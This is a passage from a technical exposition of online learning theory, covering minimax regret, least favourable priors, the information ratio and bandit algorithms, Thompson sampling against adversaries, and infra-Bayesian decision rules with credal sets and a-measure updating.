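This calculation shows only that the minimax regret is at least that large. To show that no other prior is worse, we need a learner with the same regret on every table, and this game has a simple one. The learner takes the losses so far, skips the current round and fills in the later rounds with fair coin tosses. It plays each arm with the probability that the arm would end up with the smaller total loss, counting a tie as one half. With three rounds, it plays as follows.

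| Arm with the loss in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Learner's expected loss in each round | Best arm's total loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

The other four tables are mirror images of these. The learner's regret is the same on every table, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over another.

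### What the theorem does not provide

The theorem guarantees that a good learner exists but does not identify one. Solving for a best reply to the least favourable prior may not help, because every minimax learner is a best reply to that prior but other learners can be too. In the coin game every learner has the same Bayesian regret, so always playing arm 1 is a best reply, yet its regret is 3 on the table where arm 1 has the loss in all three rounds.

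*Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010) acknowledges this limitation. It uses the same duality to develop a general theory of when online learning is possible, and it adds that Rakhlin and others derived algorithms from the minimax analysis in 2012.

The least favourable prior also does not have to resemble anyone's beliefs. A person who believed the coin prior would have no reason to learn, since past losses would carry no information about future ones. The prior behind Auer and colleagues' bandit bound gives one arm an advantage of about √(K/T), which depends on how long the game will last, whereas people's opinions about advertisements, for example, rarely depend on how many visitors a website will receive.

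Least favourable priors have a recognizable shape, which Abernethy and colleagues use to explain why some games have regret of order √T and others only ln T. In the coin game, if arm 1 has the loss with probability q, the lowest expected loss per round is min(q, 1 − q). This function has a sharp peak at q = 1/2, where the arms are tied, and the least favourable prior sets q to this value. Over T rounds, the observed frequency typically differs from 1/2 by an amount of order 1/√T. This lowers the better arm's average loss by the same amount, which adds up to regret of order √T over the whole game.

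In the guessing game with squared loss, the corresponding function is the variance, which has no sharp corners. A random deviation of order 1/√T lowers it by only about 1/T, so independent draws from a single distribution force a constant regret, equal to the variance. The opponent can do better with a prior that links the rounds. For numbers between −1 and 1, Abernethy and colleagues draw each number as 1 or −1, making whichever has come up more often slightly more likely. The sequence drifts towards an average that the learner discovers only gradually, while the best guess in hindsight benefits from it in every round. This prior forces a regret of about ln T − ln ln T.

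Linking the rounds also helps the opponent when the learner picks a point within distance 1 of the origin, in two or more dimensions, and the losses are linear with gradients of length at most 1. If independent coin tosses choose the gradients along a single line, the expected regret is about 0.8√T. The opponent can instead make each gradient a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the sum of the previous ones, and toss a coin for its sign. The learner's expected loss is still 0, but by Pythagoras' theorem the gradients sum to a vector of length exactly √T, so the best fixed point has a total loss of −√T. The resulting regret of √T matches the upper bound for gradient descent, so gradient descent is optimal in this game, including the constant.

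### Bounding regret for every prior at once

Duality is most useful when someone can bound Bayesian regret for every prior, because the same bound then applies to minimax regret. For bandits, the main tool is the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. Zimmert and Lattimore describe it informally as

(expected regret in round t)² / (expected information gained in round t).

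Let qₜ(i) be the posterior probability, before round t, that arm i has the lowest total loss over the whole table. Lattimore and Szepesvári measure Iₜ, the information gained about which arm has the lowest total loss, by the expected Bregman divergence from qₜ to the next posterior qₜ₊₁, for some regularizer F. When F is negative entropy, Iₜ is the mutual information that Russo and Van Roy used.

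In the earlier example, one of two equally promising arms always has a loss of 0 and the other always has a loss of 1. The first draw has an expected regret of 1/2 and reveals which arm is better, an information gain of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The information ratio is therefore (1/2)²/ln 2 ≈ 0.36. A low ratio means that the learner either has little regret in that round or learns a lot from it.

A learner can gain only so much information. A posterior is, on average, equal to the one before it, so the tangent term in the Bregman divergence averages to zero and leaves

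Iₜ = E[F(qₜ₊₁)] − F(qₜ).

Adding up the rounds cancels everything except the first and last values, so the expected total is at most the range of F. If the information ratio never exceeds β, the expected regret in round t is at most √(βIₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √Iₜ over T rounds is at most √T times the square root of the total information, and therefore

Bayesian regret ≤ √(β × T × range of F).

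For bandits, Lattimore and Szepesvári use the Tsallis regularizer behind Tsallis-INF, F(q) = −2 Σᵢ √q(i), and a learner that follows Thompson sampling, drawing each arm i with probability qₜ(i). The learner's expected regret in round t is the average over arms, weighted by qₜ(i), of the arm's expected loss minus its expected loss given that it is the best arm. If this difference is large for some arm, the arm's loss is distributed differently when the arm is best, so observing the loss gives information about whether that arm is best.

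To make this precise, let hᵢ be the Hellinger distance between those two distributions of arm i's loss. The gap for arm i is at most hᵢ, and the information gained is at least Σᵢ qₜ(i)^(3/2) hᵢ². Another application of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

expected regret in round t = Σᵢ qₜ(i) × gapᵢ ≤ √(Σᵢ √qₜ(i)) × √Iₜ.

The information ratio is at most √K because Σᵢ √qₜ(i) is at most √K. The range of F is at most 2√K, so the Bayesian regret is at most √(2KT) under every prior, including priors under which the losses drift or jump. By duality, some learner has regret of at most √(2KT) on every table. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 447, compared with 679 for EXP3 and 894 for mirror descent with the same regularizer and ordinary importance weighting.

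### From the Bayesian bound to an algorithm

Duality alone doesn't reveal which learner achieves the 447. Zimmert and Lattimore took a step towards finding out by connecting the information ratio to the stability term in the analysis of mirror descent. They keep mirror descent's way of drawing arms but replace its update with Bayes' rule. The Bayesian learner's expected regret in a round is then the expected drop in estimated loss from moving from qₜ to qₜ₊₁. Mirror descent's own next point makes the best possible trade between lowering the estimated loss and staying close to qₜ, so the posterior cannot do better by that measure. If the average stability term is at most ηs for every learning rate η, it follows that

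expected regret in round t ≤ ηs + Iₜ/η.

With the best η, the right-hand side is 2√(sIₜ), so the information ratio is at most 4s. Ordinary importance weighting with the Tsallis regularizer has s = √K, which gives a ratio of 4√K, four times the bound Lattimore and Szepesvári had proved directly. This explains the factor of two between the Bayesian and mirror-descent bounds. Zimmert and Lattimore removed that factor from the leading term by shifting the loss estimates.

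Their theorem turns stability bounds into Bayesian bounds. Since a worst-case bound already implies a Bayesian bound, the converse would be more useful, but they left it as an open problem. Lattimore and György (2020), in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*, solved it by applying the minimax theorem within each round instead of to the whole game.

Their algorithm, exploration by optimization, runs mirror descent but solves a convex problem before each draw. It chooses both the drawing probabilities and the formula for estimating losses to minimize the worst-case sum of three terms: the extra loss from departing from the probabilities mirror descent produces, the bias of the estimates, and the stability term. The worst case is over that round's losses and which arm is best.

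By the minimax theorem, the value of this problem is the same if the opponent first announces a joint prior over those losses and the best arm. Against a known prior, one can choose the estimates so that mirror descent's unprojected step lands exactly on the Bayesian posterior. The total cost is then at most the expected regret minus Iₜ/η. If the information ratio is at most β, this is at most √(βIₜ) − Iₜ/η, which never exceeds ηβ/4. The regret over the whole game is therefore at most

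(range of F)/η + ηβT/4,

apart from a small error from solving each round's problem approximately. With the best η, this equals √(β × T × range of F), the same as the Bayesian bound, but now for an explicit algorithm and with no prior.

The algorithm can still be impractical. If the observed loss can be any number between 0 and 1, the estimation formula has to cover infinitely many possible observations, so the optimization problem in each round has infinitely many variables. Standard software can solve this problem when there are finitely many arms and possible outcomes.

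For ordinary bandits, Lattimore and György found a formula that avoids the optimization altogether. They guessed that the estimates could be unbiased and that the learner could draw arms directly from mirror descent's probabilities p, then searched with the algebra program Mathematica. If the learner draws arm A and observes a loss ℓ, the estimate for the arm it drew is

ℓ̂(A) = (ℓ − 1/2 + η/8 + d(A))/p(A) − d(A), where d(i) = η/(8(p(i) + √p(i))),

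and the estimate for every other arm i is −d(i). On average, each estimate equals the arm's true loss plus a constant that is the same for all arms, so the differences between arms are correct. The term d(i) grows as an arm's probability falls, which stops rarely played arms from receiving very negative estimates. Zimmert and Lattimore had handled such arms with a cutoff that added 48K to their bound. With η = √(8/T), the new estimates give a regret of at most √(2KT) with no extra term, so an efficient algorithm achieves the 447.

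For convex losses in d dimensions, the same method gives an explicit algorithm that achieves Lattimore's regret bound, which is of order d^2.5 · √T up to logarithms. However, Lattimore and György had no efficient way to run the algorithm.

*Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore, 2022) showed that the information ratio also gives a lower bound on the regret of any learner. In some games, the learner must incur more regret to gain information than in a bandit problem. For example, it may see the losses only when it plays an arm that always has a loss of 1. The ratio of squared regret to information can then be arbitrarily large, but a ratio with a higher power of the regret may stay bounded. If λ is the smallest such power, minimax regret grows roughly as T^(1 − 1/λ), which is √T for λ = 2 and T^(2/3) for λ = 3. This holds for any game with finitely many arms, but it doesn't determine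 constants or logarithmic factors.

In Lattimore's proof, the opponent that forces this growth rate draws each round's losses independently from one fixed distribution. As far as the growth rate is concerned, losses that an adversary chooses freely are therefore no harder to learn from than losses drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

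## Can a Bayesian algorithm withstand an adversary?

Thompson sampling picks each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best. Its Bayesian regret is at most √(2KT) if the losses are drawn from the learner's prior, but an adversary's losses need not follow that prior. Whether the learner then fails depends on how it turns its posterior into choices, how much it observes and what its prior describes.

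Three learners play the earlier full-information game, in which exactly one of two arms has a loss of 1 in each round. The first two treat the rounds as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and start with all biases equally likely. One of them is Bayes-optimal and always plays the arm with the lower expected loss. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a bias from its posterior and playing the arm favoured by that bias. The third is the minimax learner described earlier, which simulates the remaining tosses. It also uses Thompson sampling, but with the least favourable prior, under which a fair coin decides every round. Their regrets over 10,000 rounds are as follows.

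| Learner | Same arm always has the loss | Loss alternates between the arms | Worst sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, uniform prior | at most 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | 1 | 39 | 79 |
| Thompson sampling, fair-coin prior | 40 | 40 | 40 |

(The alternation starts with the arm that the Bayes-optimal learner plays when the two are level.)

As in the earlier coin-betting example, the Bayes-optimal learner fails because of its all-or-nothing choices, not its forecasts. Kakade and Ng (2004), in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, proved that Bayesian linear and logistic regression predict well compared with the best single model in hindsight, even when an adversary chooses the data. Thompson sampling avoids all-or-nothing choices because it draws options with nearly equal probability when its posterior is nearly even.

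In *Thompson Sampling for Adversarial Bit Prediction*, Lewi, Kaplan and Mansour (2019) proved that the worst-case regret with the uniform prior is of order √T. They did this by swapping the losses of two neighbouring rounds, which leaves the benchmark unchanged and affects the learner's loss only in those rounds. If one arm has the lower total loss so far, moving its next loss a round earlier always raises the regret. The worst sequences therefore keep the arms' total losses as close as possible for as long as possible, then let them diverge. Over 10,000 rounds, the loss alternates between the arms for about 9,700 rounds and then falls on the same arm until the end.

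### Thompson sampling with bandit feedback

This guarantee does not carry over to bandit feedback. Suppose Thompson sampling starts with a separate uniform prior on each arm's probability of loss, and the opponent fills in the table like this:

| Rounds | Arm 1's loss | Arm 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 4,001–10,000 | 1 | 0 |

The learner draws each arm about 1,000 times in the first phase. In the second, it soon detects that arm 1 has improved and draws arm 2 fewer than two more times on average. In the third, arm 1 is always bad, but its record still includes 2,000 good rounds, while arm 2's record consists entirely of about 1,000 losses. Even in the last round, the learner's chance of drawing arm 2 is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. The learner's total loss is about 8,000 and arm 2's is 4,000, so the learner's regret is about 4,000. EXP3's expected regret in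 this game is at most 167.

With full information, the same learner would see arm 2 catch up after 2,000 rounds of the third phase, and its regret would be close to zero. If the phases grow in proportion to the length of the game, the bandit learner's regret stays at about 40% of the rounds.

Thompson sampling can also fail when the rule that generates rewards never changes. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) considers a setting where rewards are linear in an option's known features and an adversary chooses which options are available. The adversary offers a good option that the learner underrates, alongside one that gives no reward or information. If the learner picks the second, its posterior stays the same and the adversary can repeat the offer. The learner may then miss the better option for an exponentially long time.

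### Three arms and the worst prior

A prior designed for the game can do better than an ordinary one when the learner has full information. In *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) found the exact optimal learner for three arms when the game ends after each round with probability δ.

They first showed that an optimal opponent can give every arm the same expected reward in each round. Every learner then earns the average of the arms' rewards in expectation, so its regret is the expected gap between the leading arm's total and the average total. While one arm leads alone, its total and the average rise equally fast in expectation, so the expected gap stays the same. The expected gap grows only when arms are tied for the lead, so the opponent tries to create as many ties as possible. For small δ, it can do this by tossing a fair coin each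 round to decide whether the leader or both other arms get a reward of 1.

The optimal learner is a form of Thompson sampling against this opponent. It plays each arm with the probability that the arm will finish in the lead. If a is the leader's margin over the second arm, and b is the sum of the third arm's distances behind the other two, the probabilities are

- leader: 1 − ξᵃ/2 − ξᵇ/6
- second arm: ξᵃ/2 − ξᵇ/6
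- third arm: ξᵇ/3

where ξ is about 1 − √(2δ). Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, and the leader is 50 ahead of the second arm and 100 ahead of the third. The learner then plays them with probabilities of 73%, 23% and 4%. Its regret is about 47, and no learner can guarantee less.

This learner is also safe against other opponents. Let V be the expected final total of the best arm if the optimal opponent continues from the current totals. Slightly raising one arm's total raises V in proportion to the probability that this arm finishes first. A learner that picks each arm with this probability therefore earns roughly what each round's rewards add to V. The curvature of V adds a little more to the benchmark, but no opponent can make this addition larger than the optimal opponent does.

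Gravin and colleagues conjectured that a simple opponent, the comb, is asymptotically optimal for any number of arms. The comb ranks the arms by total reward and tosses a coin to reward either the odd ranks or the even ranks. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, completed the proof that the comb is optimal only for up to four arms. With five, the opponent should toss the coin to reward either the first- and third-ranked arms or the other three. With six or more, no fixed split by rank is optimal. The best split must also depend on the gaps in total reward between the arms, and nobody has found it. When the game lasts 10,000 rounds on average, the minimax regret is about 35, 47, 56 and 61 for two, three, four and five arms.

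### Simulating the opponent's future

Terenin and Negrea showed in 2025 that a learner doesn't need the exact worst prior. Their learner has a prior over the opponent's future rewards. Before each round it simulates the rest of the game, adds the simulated rewards to each arm's real total and plays the arm with the highest sum. With K arms, the simulated rewards can be independent normal noise with mean 0.

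This is a version of follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to each arm's total and plays the arm that then leads. Lewi and colleagues cite an earlier observation that Thompson sampling with a Gaussian prior is equivalent to this method. In Terenin and Negrea's version, the noise represents the rounds still to come, so it shrinks as the game proceeds. An earlier general analysis of perturbation methods required noise that never shrinks.

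Their proof splits regret into two parts. Prior regret is what the learner would incur if the simulated opponent were real, and excess regret is the additional regret from facing a different opponent. Let Γₜ(G) be the expected best total when the arms have real totals G and the rewards for rounds t to T are simulated. Its gradient is the learner's probability distribution pₜ, so Γₜ plays the same role as the convex conjugate F* in follow-the-regularized-leader.

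When the real rewards yₜ arrive, they replace one round of simulated ones. Removing noise with mean 0 can only lower the expected maximum, so the round's excess regret is at most

Γₜ(G + yₜ) − Γₜ(G) − ⟨pₜ, yₜ⟩.

This is a Bregman divergence, and it corresponds to the stability term in the earlier proof. More noise makes Γₜ smoother and shrinks the divergence but increases the prior regret. For losses in [0,1], noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 per round balances the two and gives a regret bound of 2√(T ln K). For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, compared with 107 for Hedge.

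The framework is more useful when the arms form a continuum. Independent noise fails because the largest of infinitely many independent normal draws is infinite. Terenin and Negrea instead use a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby points are correlated. They assume rewards are at most β in absolute value and have slopes of at most λ. With β = 1 and λ = 10, simulated rewards at points 0.1 apart have a correlation of about 0.37.

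On the d-dimensional unit cube, the regret is of order β√(Td log(1 + √d·λ/β)). The proof uses only the size and slope of the actual reward functions, which need not look like draws from the prior. The result requires full information, and the learner has to maximize a random function over the cube in every round.

### A new belief in every round

Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, handle bandit feedback by giving up the fixed prior. In each round, their learner computes an "algorithmic belief" ν, a joint distribution over that round's reward probabilities and the identity of the best arm. It chooses ν to maximize

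expected regret − (information gain)/η − KL(ν*, q)/η.

The information gain is again about which arm is best. Here ν* is the distribution of the best arm under ν, q is the posterior from the previous round, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The belief thus describes an environment in which the learner does badly and learns little, but stays not too far from the last posterior.

The learner draws an arm, observes the reward and updates ν by Bayes' rule. In adaptive posterior sampling (APS), the new posterior over the best arm gives the drawing probabilities for the next round. The learner keeps only these K probabilities.

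The proof shows that no opponent can do more damage than the belief allows for. Bayes' rule is the best update for the chosen belief, and the belief is the worst case for that update, so the two form an equilibrium. For every arm i and every opponent, it follows that

expected regret in round t relative to arm i ≤ Vₜ + E[ln(qₜ₊₁(i)/qₜ(i))]/η,

where Vₜ is the maximum value of the objective. The logarithms add up to at most ln K, because q starts at 1/K for every arm and never exceeds 1. The pseudo-regret is therefore at most (ln K)/η plus the expected sum of the Vₜ.

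Each Vₜ is at most η/4 times the information ratio, so existing bounds for Thompson sampling that assume a correct prior also hold without that assumption. For K arms and T rounds, the resulting regret bound is of order √(KT ln K). The explicit bound in the longer version of Xu and Zeevi's paper is about 1,420 for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, roughly twice the bound for EXP3.

When rewards are 0 or 1, a simplified version needs no numerical optimization. If the learner draws an arm that had probability p, the arm's new probability is

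- (1 − e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η/p)) after a reward of 1
- (e^η − 1)/(e^(η/p) − 1) after a reward of 0

and the learner rescales the other probabilities to match. With η = 0.1, one reward raises an arm's probability from 1% to 9.5%. The corresponding reward-based EXP3 update would raise it to 99.6%.

Xu and Zeevi tested this version in four kinds of environment, averaging the results over 100 runs. They compared it with algorithms including UCB1, which plays the arm with the highest plausible mean reward.

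| Environment | Set-up | Regret of APS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 16 arms with fixed reward probabilities | Lower than UCB1, similar to Thompson sampling |
| Adversarial | 16 arms, with rewards taken from 16 horizontal lines across an abstract work by Jackson Pollock | Lower than EXP3 |
| Abrupt changes | 16 arms over 4,000 rounds, with new reward probabilities after every 1,000 | Several times lower than EXP3, similar to Thompson sampling restarted at each change |
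| Steady drift | 4 arms over 4,000 rounds, with mean rewards that follow sine curves | Lowest of the algorithms tested, while Thompson sampling fails |

In the experiments with abrupt changes, the benchmark was the best arm in each block of 1,000 rounds. The regret bound does not cover that benchmark, so the good results there are purely empirical. The best learning rate varied between problems, although APS beat EXP3 on the Pollock rewards with and without careful tuning. None of the experiments included Tsallis-INF, which has proven bounds for both random and adversarial losses.

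### Priors as beliefs and priors as tools

A person could sincerely hold the uniform prior on a coin's bias. Terenin and Negrea's noise prior, like the fair-coin prior, is harder to believe because it leaves nothing to learn about future rewards. Xu and Zeevi's beliefs are even stranger. With η = 0.1, if the algorithm draws an arm with probability 1%, the simplified APS belief gives that arm about a 10% chance of yielding a reward, regardless of its past rewards.

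A learner chooses one of these priors for the regret bound it produces. A suitable choice depends on things like the range of the losses and the length of the game, and no observation can show that it was mistaken. A prior that states what the learner believes can be false, but it can also lower regret when it is roughly right. If the same arm always has the loss, Thompson sampling has a regret of 1 with the uniform prior and 40 with the fair-coin prior. Being wrong caused little regret with full information, where the uniform prior's worst regret was 79, but with bandit feedback the three-phase table produced a regret of 4,000.

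## How do infra-Bayesian rules combine a prior with pessimism?

When a prior represents real beliefs, one way to make it safer is to believe less. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy imagines a world that consists of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. It doesn't restrict the other bits, so they may follow a rule too complex for any computer.

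A Bayesian learner can't use this hypothesis as it stands. Each of its hypotheses is a probability distribution over whole sequences, so it must assign a probability to every bit, and a weighted average of such distributions is another one. The learner can only use distributions that it can compute, so it is certain that the world is simple enough to compute, which Kosoy calls a "dogmatic belief". The opponent that defeats every deterministic learner can violate this belief too, by always choosing the bit that the learner considers less likely. The learner then never gives the bit that actually comes next a probability above 1/2, however much data it has.

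*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains that the same problem arises in games between learners. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Alice plays one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions. For the bits, the set contains every distribution under which every second bit is certain to be 0. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in that set, however complicated the other bits are. Suppose the learner may bet 1 at even odds on each bit, or abstain. Betting on 0 at every second bit wins 1 each time. A bet on any other bit might lose, so a learner that assumes the worst abstains there.

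### Credal sets and laws

These sets are credal sets, which Kosoy and Pathak define as nonempty, closed and convex sets of probability distributions. With two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. If an urn holds 100 balls and at most 25 are red, the probability of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25. The learner knows these limits but does not consider any value between them more likely than another. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

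The lower expectation of a reward is its smallest expected value over the distributions in a credal set C:

lower expectation of f = min over P in C of E_P[f].

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with two bets. If the probability of red lies between q_min and q_max, the learner will pay up to 100 × q_min for a bet that pays 100 on red, and up to 100 × (1 − q_max) for a bet that pays 100 otherwise. For an interval from 0.3 to 0.45, these prices are 30 and 55. They add up to 85, while a Bayesian's two prices would add up to 100. The difference of 15 is 100 times the width of the interval.

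Requiring the set to be closed and convex doesn't change the worst-case expected reward. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so adding mixtures to a set never lowers the minimum. A learner that considers only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 possible has the same lower expectations as one that also allows every probability in between.

A law assigns each arm a credal set of distributions over outcomes. In Kosoy and Pathak's version of the game, the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the outcome is drawn from it. Since the adversary moves after seeing the arm, randomizing cannot raise the lower expectation above that of the best single arm. Randomizing helped in the earlier games because the opponent had to set the losses before the learner's draw. The law's maximin value is the highest lower expectation of any arm.

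When early choices in a game affect later outcomes, a law assigns each policy a credal set over whole histories. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of maximizing the lower expectation under a single law from axioms about preferences.

### The decision rule

An infra-Bayesian learner has a prior over laws. If wᵢ is the prior weight of law i, and Λᵢ(π) is the credal set that the law assigns to policy π, the learner chooses the policy that maximizes

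Σᵢ wᵢ × min over P in Λᵢ(π) of E_P[total reward].

The infra-Bayesian rule finds the worst-case expected reward under each law, then averages these values across laws using the prior. This reduces to ordinary Bayesian expected reward if every credal set contains a single distribution, and to pure maximin if one law has all the weight.

Suppose a learner chooses once among three arms, each of which pays 1 or 0. Law 1 has a prior weight of 0.7 and law 2 has 0.3. The first two columns of numbers give each arm's probability of paying 1 under the two laws, and the last three give its value under three decision rules.

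| Arm | Law 1 | Law 2 | Bayes with midpoints | Infra-Bayesian | Worst case over both laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.2 | **0.52** | 0.35 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | **0.48** | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.4** |

Each rule picks a different arm. The Bayesian's choice depends on using the midpoint of each interval. If the Bayesian put A's probability under law 1 at 0.6 instead of 0.7, it would value A at 0.45 and pick B. The infra-Bayesian learner can pick B without choosing a point in the interval because, averaged over the prior, B earns 0.48 whatever the true probabilities are, whereas A might earn only 0.35.

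A learner that assumes the worst over both laws ignores their prior weights, so it would pick C even if law 2's weight were one in a million. The infra-Bayesian learner prefers C to B only when law 2's weight is above 1/2.

Kosoy points out that the infra-Bayesian learner acts like a pure maximin learner with one large credal set. This set contains every average that can be formed by choosing one distribution from each law's set and applying the prior weights. For arm A, the probability of success in this set ranges from 0.35 to 0.69. The two descriptions are equivalent because the distributions can be chosen separately for each law, so the minimum of the average is the average of the minimums. Similarly, a Bayesian acts as if it had a single averaged distribution.

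### Updating on what happened

One way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* provides axioms for this method, sometimes called full Bayesian updating. However, a learner that updates this way can abandon the plan it judged best beforehand.

An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the learner receives 1. Otherwise, the learner finds out that it isn't yellow, bets on red or black, and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

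Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. The learner then wins on black or yellow, which has probability 2/3 for every possible urn. If it plans to bet on red, it wins on red or yellow, which has probability only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls.

Now suppose the ball is not yellow and the learner updates each distribution separately. The conditional probability of red is 1/3 if the urn has 60 black balls and 1 if it has none, so the conditional probability of black ranges from 2/3 down to 0. Red now has a lower expectation of 1/3 and black has 0, so the learner switches to red. It has swapped a plan worth 2/3 for one worth 1/3, even though the original plan already accounted for this observation. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency.

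The learner goes wrong by forgetting the yellow balls. An urn with no black balls is bad for a bet on black, but it has 60 yellow balls, and drawing one of those would have paid 1. These two effects cancelled when the learner made the plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps track of both. It turns each distribution into a pair (m, b), called an affine measure or a-measure. Here m is the original distribution restricted to the outcomes still possible, without rescaling it to sum to one, and the offset b is the expected reward from the outcomes that did not happen. The value of a reward function f under this pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. The two extreme urns in the example become the following pairs.

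| Urn | m(red) | m(black) | Offset b | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 black, 0 yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 black, 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, the same as before the draw, so the learner keeps its plan. The other urns lie between these two and cannot change either minimum.

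The last step shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This does not change which choice is best. If the credal set contains a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every choice, and the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working learner that uses this update on small problems. It needs to store only the corners of the set, because the update maps straight lines to straight lines and so creates no new corners. As a check, they gave it a single pair containing the same hypotheses as a Bayesian learner, and the two behaved identically on four two-armed bandits with matched random draws.

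Unusually, the update depends on rewards the learner can no longer receive. If yellow had paid 0 instead of 1, the best plan would have been to bet on red, and the learner would still prefer red after the draw. So the same observation leads to different choices depending on what yellow would have paid.

The weights of laws can also depend on those lost rewards. When an observation arrives, the learner multiplies each law's weight by a factor. This factor is the law's value if every remaining reward were 1, minus its value if every remaining reward were 0. For a law with one distribution, it is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For example, the learner might give equal weight to the law about the unknown urn and to a second law under which the urn has 30 balls of each colour. If the learner then observes that the ball isn't yellow, the second law's factor is 2/3. The first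 law's factor is 1 if yellow pays 1, but 1/3 if yellow pays 0. The first law's new weight is therefore 60% if yellow pays 1 and 33% if yellow pays 0.

Economists had already found the main idea. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) studied update rules that assign a fixed payoff to the event that did not occur. They worked partly with Choquet expected utility, a theory in which the probabilities of separate events need not add up. According to Wang's (2003) summary, they showed that the updated preferences fit the same theory only if the fixed payoff is the highest or lowest possible.

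In the urn example, if yellow pays 1, the highest reward, the update amounts to keeping only the urn that made the observation most likely, the one with 60 black balls. If yellow pays 0, the update keeps only the urn that made the observation least likely. If yellow pays 1/2, both extreme urns matter and their offsets differ, so no credal set can represent the result. Infra-Bayesianism handles such cases by allowing sets of pairs. Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with the update rule and regards the connection to reinforcement learning as the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism.

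One could object that a learner has no reason to consider the case of a yellow ball once it knows that the ball wasn't yellow. Kosoy answers that learning theorists define their guarantees from the standpoint of the prior, so a learner designed to meet them should keep to the plan that looked best under the prior. It could do this without updating, by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it, but the number of policies grows enormously with the length of the game.

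### Pessimism as a concave function

We can also describe these sets by the number they assign to each reward function, a description Kosoy finds more elegant. A probability distribution assigns each reward function its expected value. This assignment is linear, so the value of an average of two reward functions is the average of their values. A set of pairs (m, b) assigns each reward function f the smallest value of m(f) + b. This assignment is concave, because the minimum of several linear functions, with or without constants added, is concave.

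Conversely, under technical conditions, any concave way of valuing reward functions that never gives a higher value to lower rewards corresponds to a set of pairs. This is because a concave function equals, at each point, the lowest of the straight lines or planes that lie on or above it, which is the concave version of the fact behind convex conjugates. Kosoy calls either form an infradistribution. Credal sets are the special case with no offsets, in which every m is a probability distribution.

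Concavity means that the lower expectation of an average of two rewards is at least the average of their lower expectations. In the urn with 90 balls, a reward of 1 for black has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a reward of 1 for yellow. Their average, a reward of 1/2 for either colour, has a lower expectation of 1/3.

A familiar formula provides an example that is not a credal set. Let p be a probability distribution over outcomes, f a reward function and η > 0. Then

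−(1/η) ln E_p[exp(−ηf)] = min over q of (E_q[f] + KL(q, p)/η),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right-hand side is the worst case over all distributions q, but each q carries an offset that grows with its distance from p.

To prove the identity, let Z = E_p[exp(−ηf)] and define the distribution q\*(x) = p(x) exp(−ηf(x))/Z. Substituting q\* into the definition of the divergence gives

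KL(q, q\*) = KL(q, p) + ηE_q[f] + ln Z.

Dividing by η and rearranging,

E_q[f] + KL(q, p)/η = −(1/η) ln Z + KL(q, q\*)/η.

The last term is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*, so the minimum is −(1/η) ln Z.

As η approaches 0, the offset for any distribution other than p grows without bound, and the value approaches the Bayesian mean E_p[f]. As η grows, the offsets vanish and the value approaches the lowest reward that has positive probability under p. For a fair coin that pays 0 or 1, the value is 0.49 for η = 0.1, 0.38 for η = 1 and 0.07 for η = 10. Economists know this formula as the multiplier preferences of Hansen and Sargent. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* places it in the broader family of variational preferences, which also includes the maximin rule for credal sets.

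The same expression appeared in the analysis of Hedge. If p is Hedge's current distribution over arms and f is the vector of losses, the left-hand side is the mix loss and q\* is Hedge's next distribution. Hedge moves towards q\* to lower the learner's losses, whereas in the pessimistic version an imagined opponent chooses q to lower the learner's rewards. In both cases, the divergence limits how far q can move from p. Raising η loosens this limit, which brings Hedge closer to following the leader and makes the pessimistic version more pessimistic.

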